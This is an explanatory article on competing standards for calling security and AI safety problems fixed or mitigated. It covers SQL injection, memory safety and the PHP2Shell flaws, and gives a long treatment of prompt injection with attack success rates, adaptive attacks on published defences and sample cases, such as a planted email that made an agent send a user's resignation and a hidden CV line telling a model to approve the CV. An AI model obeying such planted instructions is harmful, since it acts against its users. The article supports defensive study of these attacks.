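# Fix or mitigation: competing standards for calling an AI safety problem solved

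## What it means to call a safety problem fixed or mitigated

A programmer can write a database query so that nothing a user types will run as a command. An AI agent, a program in which a language model reads material and takes actions for its user, might resist 99% of attackers' instructions.

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, error or the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. Some people in the field call a problem "solved" only when the failure is impossible under stated assumptions. Others use the word if the failure is rare, takes substantial resources to cause, or is not worth causing. The disagreement is older than AI safety, and much of its vocabulary comes from computer security.

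### Fix, mitigation and residual risk

A fix is a change that makes a whole class of failure impossible, provided that stated assumptions hold and people apply the change correctly. A mitigation makes a failure less likely, harder to cause or less harmful, but does not rule it out. The query is a fix, and the agent's resistance is a mitigation.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defends the proviso about correct application, which may look like an escape clause, while arguing against the common view that no security fix works every time. Willison's example is the parameterised query, the technique behind the database example above. If Willison misapplies it and someone reports the mistake, correcting it restores full protection. This seems a reasonable way to draw the line, because a misapplied fix contains a definite error that someone can find and repair, whereas an agent that obeys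 one hostile instruction in a hundred may contain no such error.

The words "whole class" also matter, because a patch that closes one flaw in a program leaves other flaws of the same sort in place. Similarly, training a model to refuse one known jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse) deals only with that input and perhaps similar ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines residual risk as the portion of risk that remains once security measures are in place (NIST's *residual risk*). Mitigations leave some residual risk by definition. Fixes also leave some, because an assumption may turn out to be false, somebody may apply the change wrongly, and other classes of failure remain, so a system with several fixes can still be dangerous.

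Official vocabulary divides the matter differently. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a NIST publication, list four responses to the risk from vulnerable software:

- Accept: leave the software as it is, because existing controls seem sufficient or the likely damage is small.
- Mitigate: eliminate the vulnerability, for example with a patch, or add controls such as firewalls that make it harder to exploit.
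- Transfer: share the consequences with another party, for example by buying insurance.
- Avoid: remove the exposure altogether, for example by uninstalling the software.

NIST's "mitigate" therefore includes eliminating the vulnerability, so it is broader than mitigation as defined above. A patch that ends a class of failure is a fix in the strict sense and a mitigation on NIST's list. Uninstalling the program also ends the failure, but NIST classifies that as "avoid". Souppaya and Scarfone observe that patches and upgrades are the only responses that can completely eliminate vulnerabilities without removing functionality. The distinction also matters for AI agents, because a change can meet the definition of a fix even if it removes useful functions. Cutting an agent off from email ends every attack that arrives by email, but it also prevents the agent from helping with the inbox.

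The narrower usage has precedents in the same profession. Later in their guide, Souppaya and Scarfone tell organisations to plan to "replace emergency mitigations with permanent fixes". OASIS, a standards body, lists permanent fixes and mitigations separately in its format for security advisories, where a sample entry describes a vendor that "has released a mitigation and is working to fully resolve the issue". W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets standards for the web, uses "reduce" instead of "mitigate" in its list of responses, because in ordinary conversation people call any response to a risk a mitigation. If a company is said to have "mitigated" a problem, readers cannot tell from the word alone whether the problem is still there.

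### Threat models

Whether a failure "cannot occur" depends on what might cause it. A threat model is a statement of who or what might cause the failure, and with what access, knowledge and resources. RFC 3552, an internet engineering document, defines the term more narrowly, as the capabilities that a defender assumes an attacker can use against a resource (quoted in *definitions?*, a 2019 message to an engineers' mailing list on threat models). W3C reads "threat" most broadly, including dangers that have no particular person behind them. The broader reading suits AI better, since the source of a failure may be an ordinary user's odd request or the model itself.

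People disagree about how much to write down about attackers. W3C advises modelling the system in detail and leaving attackers out of the diagram, because assumptions about what attackers cannot do may leave a designer open to unforeseen attacks. This is good advice for someone who hopes to remove a weakness entirely, but it is hard to follow for anyone who wants to say what resources an attack takes or how often it succeeds, because neither figure means much without specifying the attacker.

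One way round the difficulty is to assume a strong attacker. The OpenID Foundation (2025) does this for FAPI 2.0, a set of rules for secure login and authorisation between online services. It assumes attackers have very broad capabilities, then sets goals the rules must meet, for instance that no attacker can force a user to be logged in under the attacker's identity. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its September 2026 system card (a published account of a model's testing) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Some of its tests use a threat model it calls "deliberately permissive", in which the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers typically have neither advantage.

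### What a change achieves and how anyone shows it

Arguments about whether a problem is solved often fail to separate two questions: whether the change eliminated the problem or reduced it, and what evidence supports that conclusion. Four common kinds of evidence are a mathematical proof, the resources an attack requires, a measured failure rate, and the economics of attacking or of paying for the damage.

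A fix can rest on evidence other than formal proof. Willison, for example, offers no theorem for parameterised queries. The case for them is that the database receives the command and the user's text separately, so it does not treat the text as a command. Formally verifying the database software would raise confidence that the mechanism works as its designers say, but it would not change what the mechanism achieves when it works.

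A proof may establish very little. Suppose a researcher proves that a filter blocks every hostile instruction shorter than 20 characters. The theorem is correct, but attackers will write longer instructions. Similarly, if an attack used to succeed 45% of the time, a proof that it succeeds at most 40% of the time against a new defence guarantees only a small mitigation.

A system can have no failures in a test whether the problem has been fixed or only mitigated well enough for that test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, for example, uses "solved" to describe a zero success rate for attacks across 129 test scenarios. (In prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads, and the system obeys it as an instruction.) Willison (2026) was more cautious about another system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, because someone with a more sophisticated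 approach might still get through.

### The four standards as claims

Each kind of evidence becomes a standard once someone states what would count as success. In the statements below, italics mark the blanks to be filled in: the conditions the statement covers, the attacker or other cause of failure it considers, how much confidence it deserves and how long it holds.

- Proof standard: under *these assumptions*, no *attacker or other cause with these capabilities* can produce the failure (or can produce it with probability above *this bound*), with *this confidence* that the assumptions match the real system, for as long as *these parts* stay unchanged.
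- Attack-cost standard: under *these conditions*, an attacker with *this access and skill* needs at least *this much time, money or computation* to cause the failure, with *this confidence*, until *this date*.
- Failure-rate standard: in *this kind of use*, against *these attackers or ordinary users*, the failure occurs in fewer than *this share* of *attempts, tasks or targets*, with *this confidence*, over *this period*.
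- Economic standard: under *these prices and incentives*, attacks do not pay for *these attackers*, or the remaining losses stay below *this sum* and *this party* can pay them, with *this confidence*, over *this period*.

People who announce results tend to leave some details unspecified, and the meaning of a claim can change a great deal depending on how those details are filled in. Anthropic's coding tests illustrate this for failure rates. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, a security-testing firm, made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 scenarios. The target was Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and with detectors that inspect material before the model acts on it. The attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts, and it succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios (27.5%). Both are failure rates for the same test, but the second is about 70 times the first because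 it counts scenarios instead of attempts.

Specifying the attacker matters at least as much. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model with the same type of detector, the stronger attacker succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, up from 0.39%, and broke all 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably regards it as a stress test rather than a picture of expected threats, but a reader who saw only the lower figure could not guess the higher one.

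Naming the model may not fully describe the test conditions. In the coding tests, Anthropic's safety filters diverted some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Of the requests sent to Opus 5 that received a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 57%. The measured rate therefore applies to the models and filters together.

Most of the doubt about a proof concerns its assumptions. A theorem about a login protocol remains true for ever, but it stops supporting the claim that a particular service is secure if the service departs from the protocol or attackers gain capabilities beyond those assumed in the theorem. Oddly, an organisation can meet the economic standard by buying insurance, which changes who bears the loss without changing how likely the failure is.

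### Repeated attempts

Attackers who fail can often try again, so a success rate per attempt is of limited use without the number of attempts. The usual calculation is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

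1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent resists 99% of hostile instructions, the chance p that any one attempt succeeds is 0.01. Over 100 attempts, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To hold it to 1% over 100 attempts, the agent would have to resist about 99.99% of instructions. The chance stays at zero for any number of attempts k only if p is zero, which is why the last percentage point matters so much to people who want a fix.

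When p and k are both small, the result is close to p times k. *LaCache* (2026), a paper on saving computation by reusing a language model's stored answers to similar questions, applies the formula to an adversary who plants several attack candidates in the store. For one attack with a 0.42% chance per candidate, the formula gives about 2% for five candidates and 19% for 50. The paper's simulations closely match these predictions, but they draw candidates at random with replacement, which makes the draws independent by construction. The match therefore checks the arithmetic without testing whether real candidates are independent.

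Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker may send the same email to a thousand inboxes read by copies of one agent, and an email that fools one copy will probably fool many. Published test results therefore differ from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for a model released in November 2025. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 with the original attacker.

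| Model tested | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 with detectors | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% |

The formula overstates the attacker's success in every row, probably because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one target and never against nine others. The average success rate is 1%, as in the example of the 99% agent. After 100 attempts at each target, the attacker has almost certainly broken only the weak one, so about 10% of the targets are broken, rather than the 63% the formula gives.

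*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) turns this into a model for jailbreaks in which each harmful question has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and attempts are independent only within a question. If those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, then for large N the share of questions still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many questions have a chance of success close to zero. This is much slower than the formula's exponential decline. With α at 0.1, halving the share of unbroken questions takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

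This gives a defender only limited reassurance. The average falls below the formula because successes are concentrated on weak targets, and an attacker who can find those targets needs fewer attempts than the average suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure also raises p. But repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, as Anthropic points out, and a defender who notices them early can keep k small.

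## Software security and the difference between removing bugs and hindering attackers

### How parameterised queries end SQL injection

Many websites fetch their records from a database by sending it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop lets customers look up their orders by surname. The simplest program pastes whatever the customer types between two quotation marks and sends the result to the database:

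`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This works for Smith. It fails for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the surname early and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. The same flaw lets a visitor type `Smith' OR 'a'='a` and produce a valid command with a different meaning:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith' OR 'a'='a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", every row meets the condition, and the visitor sees everybody's orders. This is SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it by changing the order of events:

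1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname will go: `SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database parses the command, meaning that it works out the structure: fetch items from the rows whose surname equals one value, which has yet to arrive.
3. The program sends the surname separately.
4. The database compares that text with the surname in each row. It never parses the text, so apostrophes and the word OR are only characters to match.

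O'Brien can now find an order, and the visitor's text returns nothing unless it matches a customer's surname. Blocking apostrophes instead would have stopped O'Brien from searching by surname. It would also have left the database parsing customers' text as part of the query, and an attack on a numeric field needs no apostrophes.

The guarantee has limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column, so a program that lets visitors choose which column to sort a table by, and pastes their choice into the command, is still open to injection. The software that carries queries to the database must also work properly. In 2026 researchers at Positive Technologies, a security company, helped patch two flaws in database components of the programming language PHP that could have allowed SQL injection or knocked systems offline.

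### One bug and a class of bugs

Rewriting the shop's surname query removes one bug. The site may have hundreds of other queries, and this class of bug disappears from the program only when all of them keep commands and data separate. The surest way to achieve this is to give programmers a database library that only allows queries written this way.

Even then, the class survives in everyone else's programs. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recounts that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when few sites had dealt with the risk. (The post's main argument is that prompt injection has no such remedy, because a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text.)

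The old method lasted so long partly because vulnerable sites ran normally until somebody attacked them, since a database cannot distinguish pasted text from the rest of a valid command. Developers also had to find and rewrite each query, sometimes in programs whose original programmers had left. According to David C, it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring about better defaults, and SQL injection is now rare in websites. Even a good fix will probably spread slowly if it depends on thousands of people remembering to use it.

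### Memory safety and exploit mitigations

Memory-safety bugs have a similar history, but on a larger scale. In C and C++, programmers are largely responsible for keeping a program within the memory set aside for each purpose. If a program reserves 16 bytes for a name and copies in 40, the extra 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the address from which the program will continue running, in which case whoever supplied the name can influence what runs. Another common bug is using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes.

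Memory-safe languages rule these bugs out. In Rust, the best-known recent example, the compiler checks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory and rejects code that breaks the rules. The finished program also stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Some low-level work, such as controlling hardware, needs operations that the compiler cannot check, which programmers must put in blocks marked "unsafe".

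Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The usual figure for the industry is about 70%. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50, according to earlier Google figures cited in The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust, so Android still contains a lot of C and C++.

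Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Google calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold. People have had longer to search the older code, and one bug is a tiny sample. But if the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 5.6 bugs, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than for C and C++.

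The one vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the guarantee for the rest assumes that programmers have written those blocks correctly. That assumption can fail even in Rust's core and standard libraries. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to find memory-safety bugs there, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger. The bugs were errors in particular pieces of unsafe code, so people could fix them without giving up the general approach.

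Memory safety does not help with other classes of bug. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that the Rust versions of basic commands in Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, drew 44 security advisories, none of which concerned memory.

Exploit mitigations take the bug as given and make it harder to use. Three common ones are:

- Address randomisation: the operating system loads the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can redirect the program does not know where to send it.
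- Stack canaries: the program keeps a secret random value in memory just before the address it will return to. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the value too, and the program stops when it notices.
- Memory tagging: the processor gives each block of memory, and each pointer meant to use it, a small label. If the labels differ, the program stops.

How well these mitigations work depends on what the attacker can learn. One extra bug that reveals an address may be enough to defeat address randomisation. A typical canary on a 64-bit Linux system has seven random bytes, which gives about 72 million billion possibilities. But some servers handle each connection in a new copy of the same process, with the same canary. If attackers can overwrite the canary one byte at a time, they can use crashes to rule out wrong guesses for each byte, and they need at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts.

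David C places memory tagging alongside parameterised queries as a measure that addresses the root of the problem. This seems generous. Arm's version has only 16 possible tags, so a stray pointer's tag will sometimes match the memory's tag by chance.

Mitigations can still completely prevent attackers from exploiting a particular bug. In the CrabbyAVIF case, Android's memory allocator had placed forbidden zones around the relevant block, so the overflow caused a crash and an attacker could not have exploited it. The allocator also helped Google find the bug, because a crash is easier to notice than silent corruption. Vander Stoep calls such layers essential but says they substantially reduce performance, take a lot of programmers' time, and do not provide enough assurance. Attackers can get past them by chaining several memory bugs together, so the layers work better when there are fewer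 bugs.

### What Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, sets two tests for whether a reported flaw deserves a security update. The flaw must defeat the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and it must be severe enough. If it meets both tests, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, Microsoft will by default only consider the flaw for a later version of Windows, though it allows itself exceptions.

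A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten for Windows. For example, one user must not be able to read another's files without permission, and a program in one virtual machine must not be able to tamper with a neighbouring virtual machine. Microsoft treats some security features as it treats these boundaries, because it expects the features to work without limitations built into their design.

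Defence-in-depth features have such limitations. Microsoft says that bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also have found a flaw in a security boundary or got in another way, such as by tricking a user.

| Category | Example | Default response to a sufficiently severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Separation between one user's data and another's | Update or guidance |
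| Security feature with a robust goal | BitLocker, which encrypts disks | Update or guidance |
| Defence-in-depth feature | Address randomisation; User Account Control | Consideration for a later version |
| Explicit non-boundary | Separation between an administrator and the core of Windows | Consideration for a later version |

Microsoft does not promise to fix ways around User Account Control, the window that asks permission before a program makes changes to the computer, though many Windows users probably think of it as a barrier. Readers also can't tell from a feature's stated goal whether Microsoft classes it as a boundary. Address randomisation is not classed as one, but its goal, that an attacker cannot predict the layout of memory, sounds as absolute as the goals of the listed boundaries.

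Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* offer up to $100,000 for a new technique that universally bypasses its current mitigations, and up to $45,000 for one that defeats the design of a single mitigation. Microsoft may use these techniques to improve later versions, but it has not committed to releasing an update for each one.

This is a working rule about what a vendor promises, and it is little guide to how secure Windows is. Microsoft promises to treat each serious breach of a boundary as a defect, but researchers keep finding flaws in the boundaries, so a boundary is not a fix in the sense used here. It would be useful to apply the same test to AI safeguards by asking whether the developer will repair a safeguard that someone gets past, or reply that it was only ever meant to make attacks harder.

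### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Microsoft's reason for leaving bypasses alone assumes that an attacker will have trouble finding the other flaw, and AI is making that assumption less safe. PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites, and on 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two memory-safety bugs, together known as PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that the bugs let an attacker run code on almost any PHP server without logging in. The security firm Calif found the first bug in August with help from an OpenAI model, in an audit that OpenAI funded. The Google-owned security company Wiz later found both independently, using models from Google and OpenAI.

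Humans had already found one of the problems that AI is often credited with discovering. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces it to a 2020 report by a user who noticed that very long inputs could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind. It looked harmless, and human auditors came across it again in 2024, during a review that lasted almost two months and found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Nobody showed how to exploit it, and PHP's developers left it in place.

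*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, on why the repair was delayed. The fear was that it would break existing software or force changes on many outside developers. Work stalled repeatedly, partly because of "the lack of a known path to remote code execution". Calif's researchers found a path within days of starting, using models that anyone could buy. They thought their knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

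For that bug, AI mainly made exploitation cheaper. An attack has at least two costs: finding a bug and building an exploit that gets past the mitigations. Suppose, with invented figures, that these cost $100,000 and $50,000. If AI cuts the cost of finding a bug to $1,000, the attack costs $51,000 instead of $150,000, and the mitigations account for nearly all of that. A way to bypass them, which was useless without a rare bug, is then most of what an attacker needs. If AI also cuts the cost of exploitation, little of the original cost remains.

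That had not fully happened by the end of October. *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026) describes putting the key to $500 of bitcoin on a vulnerable server and inviting strangers to take it. Tens of thousands tried over about 26 hours. Two ran the program that displayed the key, but only one got the key out. Pavur concluded that relatively unskilled attackers with AI could not yet exploit this kind of flaw. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also thought the difficulty of the bugs had held most attackers back, and called this luck.

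The experiment offered a small prize and used one server, and the winner had to tailor the exploit to that server's configuration. Better-equipped attackers did more. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the alarm had been an overreaction. Both views can be right, because the bugs were too awkward for mass attacks but still useful to a skilled group with a specific target.

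The patches removed particular bugs but not the class of bugs they belonged to. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the PHP Foundation acknowledged a third flaw within days, but left the repair to a routine release because exploitation required "a very unlikely combination" of settings. The need for unlikely settings is a better reason to wait than the absence of a known exploit, since even a cleverer attacker cannot choose a server's settings. phpAfterShell, a vulnerability reported in late November, reopened the route that PHP2Shell had used, according to Arghire (2026) in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

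### Faster patching and rewriting

Defenders have the same tools, and they can often start first. OpenAI describes a "Defender's Window" in which AI finds serious flaws before criminals do. The PHP case partly supports this, because Calif reported its findings on 11 August and large hosting companies received patches before the public announcement. But finding an exploit took days, while producing and releasing the fix took ten weeks, and somebody was attempting attacks before the window closed. Whittaker adds that bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, so making bugs easier to find may just lengthen the queue of reports.

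Rewriting code in a memory-safe language may prove the more important use of AI, since it can remove the whole class of memory-safety bugs. At Google's historical density of these vulnerabilities, a 500,000-line C program would contain about 500, and nobody could be confident of having patched them all. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C image library, in Rust. Google tested the translation partly by differential fuzzing, which feeds many generated inputs to both versions and looks for differences. The new library ran about as fast as the old one. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that the AI's translations still needed human oversight.

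Larger programs have also switched languages. Botmonster Tech reports that AI agents translated 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. It thinks one person with AI agents can now translate a big project if it has good tests. PHP would be harder to translate than most projects because many outside extensions depend on its internals. That dependence was one reason PHP's developers hesitated over a much smaller change in 2024.

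Patches also have to reach the machines that need them. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive the October patches. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. The owners of those servers are relying largely on the bugs being hard to exploit, and AI is making them easier to exploit.

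## Prompt injection and whether a 99% defence is a solution

When an AI agent reads its user's email, the user's request and a stranger's message both reach the model as text. A prompt injection works when the agent follows instructions in the stranger's message. Developers have made this much rarer, but people disagree about whether a reduction can ever count as a solution.

### Willison's argument

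In June 2025 Willison answered a claim that often comes up in online arguments: a defence that works 99% of the time is good enough, because no security fix is certain to work anyway. The answer has three steps:

1. Some security fixes, such as the parameterised query, work every time if people apply them correctly.
2. Attackers look for the exceptions. Willison leaves this step unstated in the 2025 post, but the argument needs it, because many systems could tolerate a failure that struck at random one time in a hundred.
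3. A defence with exceptions therefore fails. If protection against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, Willison writes, nothing people do online with a relational database would be safe.

The first step of Willison's argument is true, but it shows only that some classes of flaw can be fixed, and prompt injection may not be one of them. His argument refutes the excuse that no security measure works every time. But a 99% defence can still be useful, because an agent that resists 99% of attacks is better than one that resists half of them, provided people don't respond to the improvement by giving the agent access to something as sensitive as a bank account.

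The third step also depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Many people would accept an occasional misleading summary of a web page, but few would accept an attacker occasionally transferring their savings.

### OpenAI's comparison with scams

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), by contrast, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. OpenAI aims to keep making attacks harder until people can trust the agent as they would trust a capable colleague who knows about security.

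OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections so that it could find attacks before criminals do. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a record of how the browser agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again several times. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeed.

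The comparison with scams is partly right. Banks can operate even when some customers are deceived, because they can limit transfers, reverse some payments and absorb some losses. OpenAI similarly advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, read its confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow instructions.

But copies of an agent are much more alike than people are. An attacker can test and refine an email on one copy in private, then send it to all the others. The similarity also helps the developer, who can retrain every copy at once, which a bank can't do with its customers.

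OpenAI holds a version of the attack-cost standard but leaves most of it unspecified. The company does not state how much time or money an attack on Atlas should take, so nobody can tell when it has done enough.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for Willison's unstated step. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tests in those papers generally used either a fixed list of known attacks or a standard automated attack with little computing power.

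Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidates, scored them, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

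The table gives results for seven of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it should work | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra wording directs the model to the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
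| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | A second, disguised run checks whether outside text is driving the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but they stopped at most 5% once somebody designed attacks for them. Willison may therefore be too generous in treating 99% as a property of the defence, because the figure also depends on who has tried to break it.

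The human competitors did even better than the automated attacks, collectively succeeding in every case on a selected set of scenarios and defences, compared with 69% for the automated search.

These results mostly don't contradict OpenAI's position. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and said they were not measuring how hard each defence was to break. A defence that 500 motivated people can break might still stop a criminal who makes little effort, which is why the team thinks detectors are worth having. All 12 defences try to make the model resist an attack or to detect it in time, and none limits what the agent can do once an attack succeeds.

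### Current rates

Newer products do much better than those defences, but companies test them too differently for the results to be ranked. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5. The dots are OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email and other recurring work.

| Product and use | Attacks | Attempts | Attack success |
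|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, reading outside content | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, using a computer, code and other tools | Fixed set of 1,810 from Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Dots, reading email | Automated, written with knowledge of the agent's rules and tools | 16,600 emails in 100 runs | None |
| Dots, reading email | Adaptive, revised after each failure | 2,638 in 100 chains | None |
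| Claude Opus 5 with detectors, coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.39% of attempts, 27.5% of scenarios |

The figure in the first row is a large improvement on the previous 3.77%. But OpenAI trained Astra against the same family of automated attacker that it used in the test, so the result may overstate how well the model resists attacks. Even if the rate is accurate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 independent attempts.

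The second row has the opposite weakness, because Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026 and nobody adapted them to Astra. They still succeeded in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results for dots are the most impressive because the attacker in the adaptive test saw the agent's replies and actions and could learn from them. But the attempts within a chain build on one another, so it is safer to treat the test as 100 trials, one per chain, than as 2,638. If attackers could succeed in 3% of chains, they would still fail in all 100 about one time in 20.

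OpenAI's human testers did find weaknesses in dots. The company changed the rules about when a dot must ask for confirmation, which dealt with the problems in the scenarios it retested, and launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities. It justified the launch by how difficult the attacks were, rather than by the zero failure rates in the table. It said the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, together with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and that testers often struggled to reproduce them.

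The failure rate also depends on the model. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives a figure for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol that implies it fails about 14 times as often as Astra, if the tests were the same. OpenAI has since released newer models, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers.

Anthropic's figures have also improved. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cites Anthropic's system card for an attack success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result to that point on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But Gray Swan's more heavily trained attacker did far better against Opus 5, so these low figures also depend on the attacker.

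*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a result for Google from outside the company. The researchers took the best emails that an automated attacker had written to deceive an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them, unchanged, on other models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sent a reply that its user had not authorised in 92.6% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 63.3%. These figures are not comparable with the companies' own, because both models are older than those in the table and the emails were already known to work on a different model.

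### The NCSC's advice to limit the damage

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why a fix inside the model is unlikely. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and a candidate hides a sentence in theirs telling the model to approve it, nothing in the model's basic mechanism marks that sentence as data. Developers can train the model to prioritise its instructions, or label the CV as outside material, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data.

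This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee from the model. It is weaker as a prediction about failure rates, because a model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data can still learn to respect one nearly all the time, as the results for Astra suggest. It also applies only to current language models, and someone might one day build a model that handles the two separately.

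David C borrows the idea of a confused deputy from computer security. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks designers should plan for that.

In practice this means assuming that an attacker who can get text in front of the model can use any tool the model can use. Ordinary software, which is not vulnerable to prompt injection, should then restrict those tools. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do.

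David C also advises designers to make attacks harder, for instance by clearly marking text from outside sources, and to log failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, the system may not be a good use for a language model. Few AI companies tell customers this, but it is sometimes the right advice.

### Designs that hold when the model is fooled

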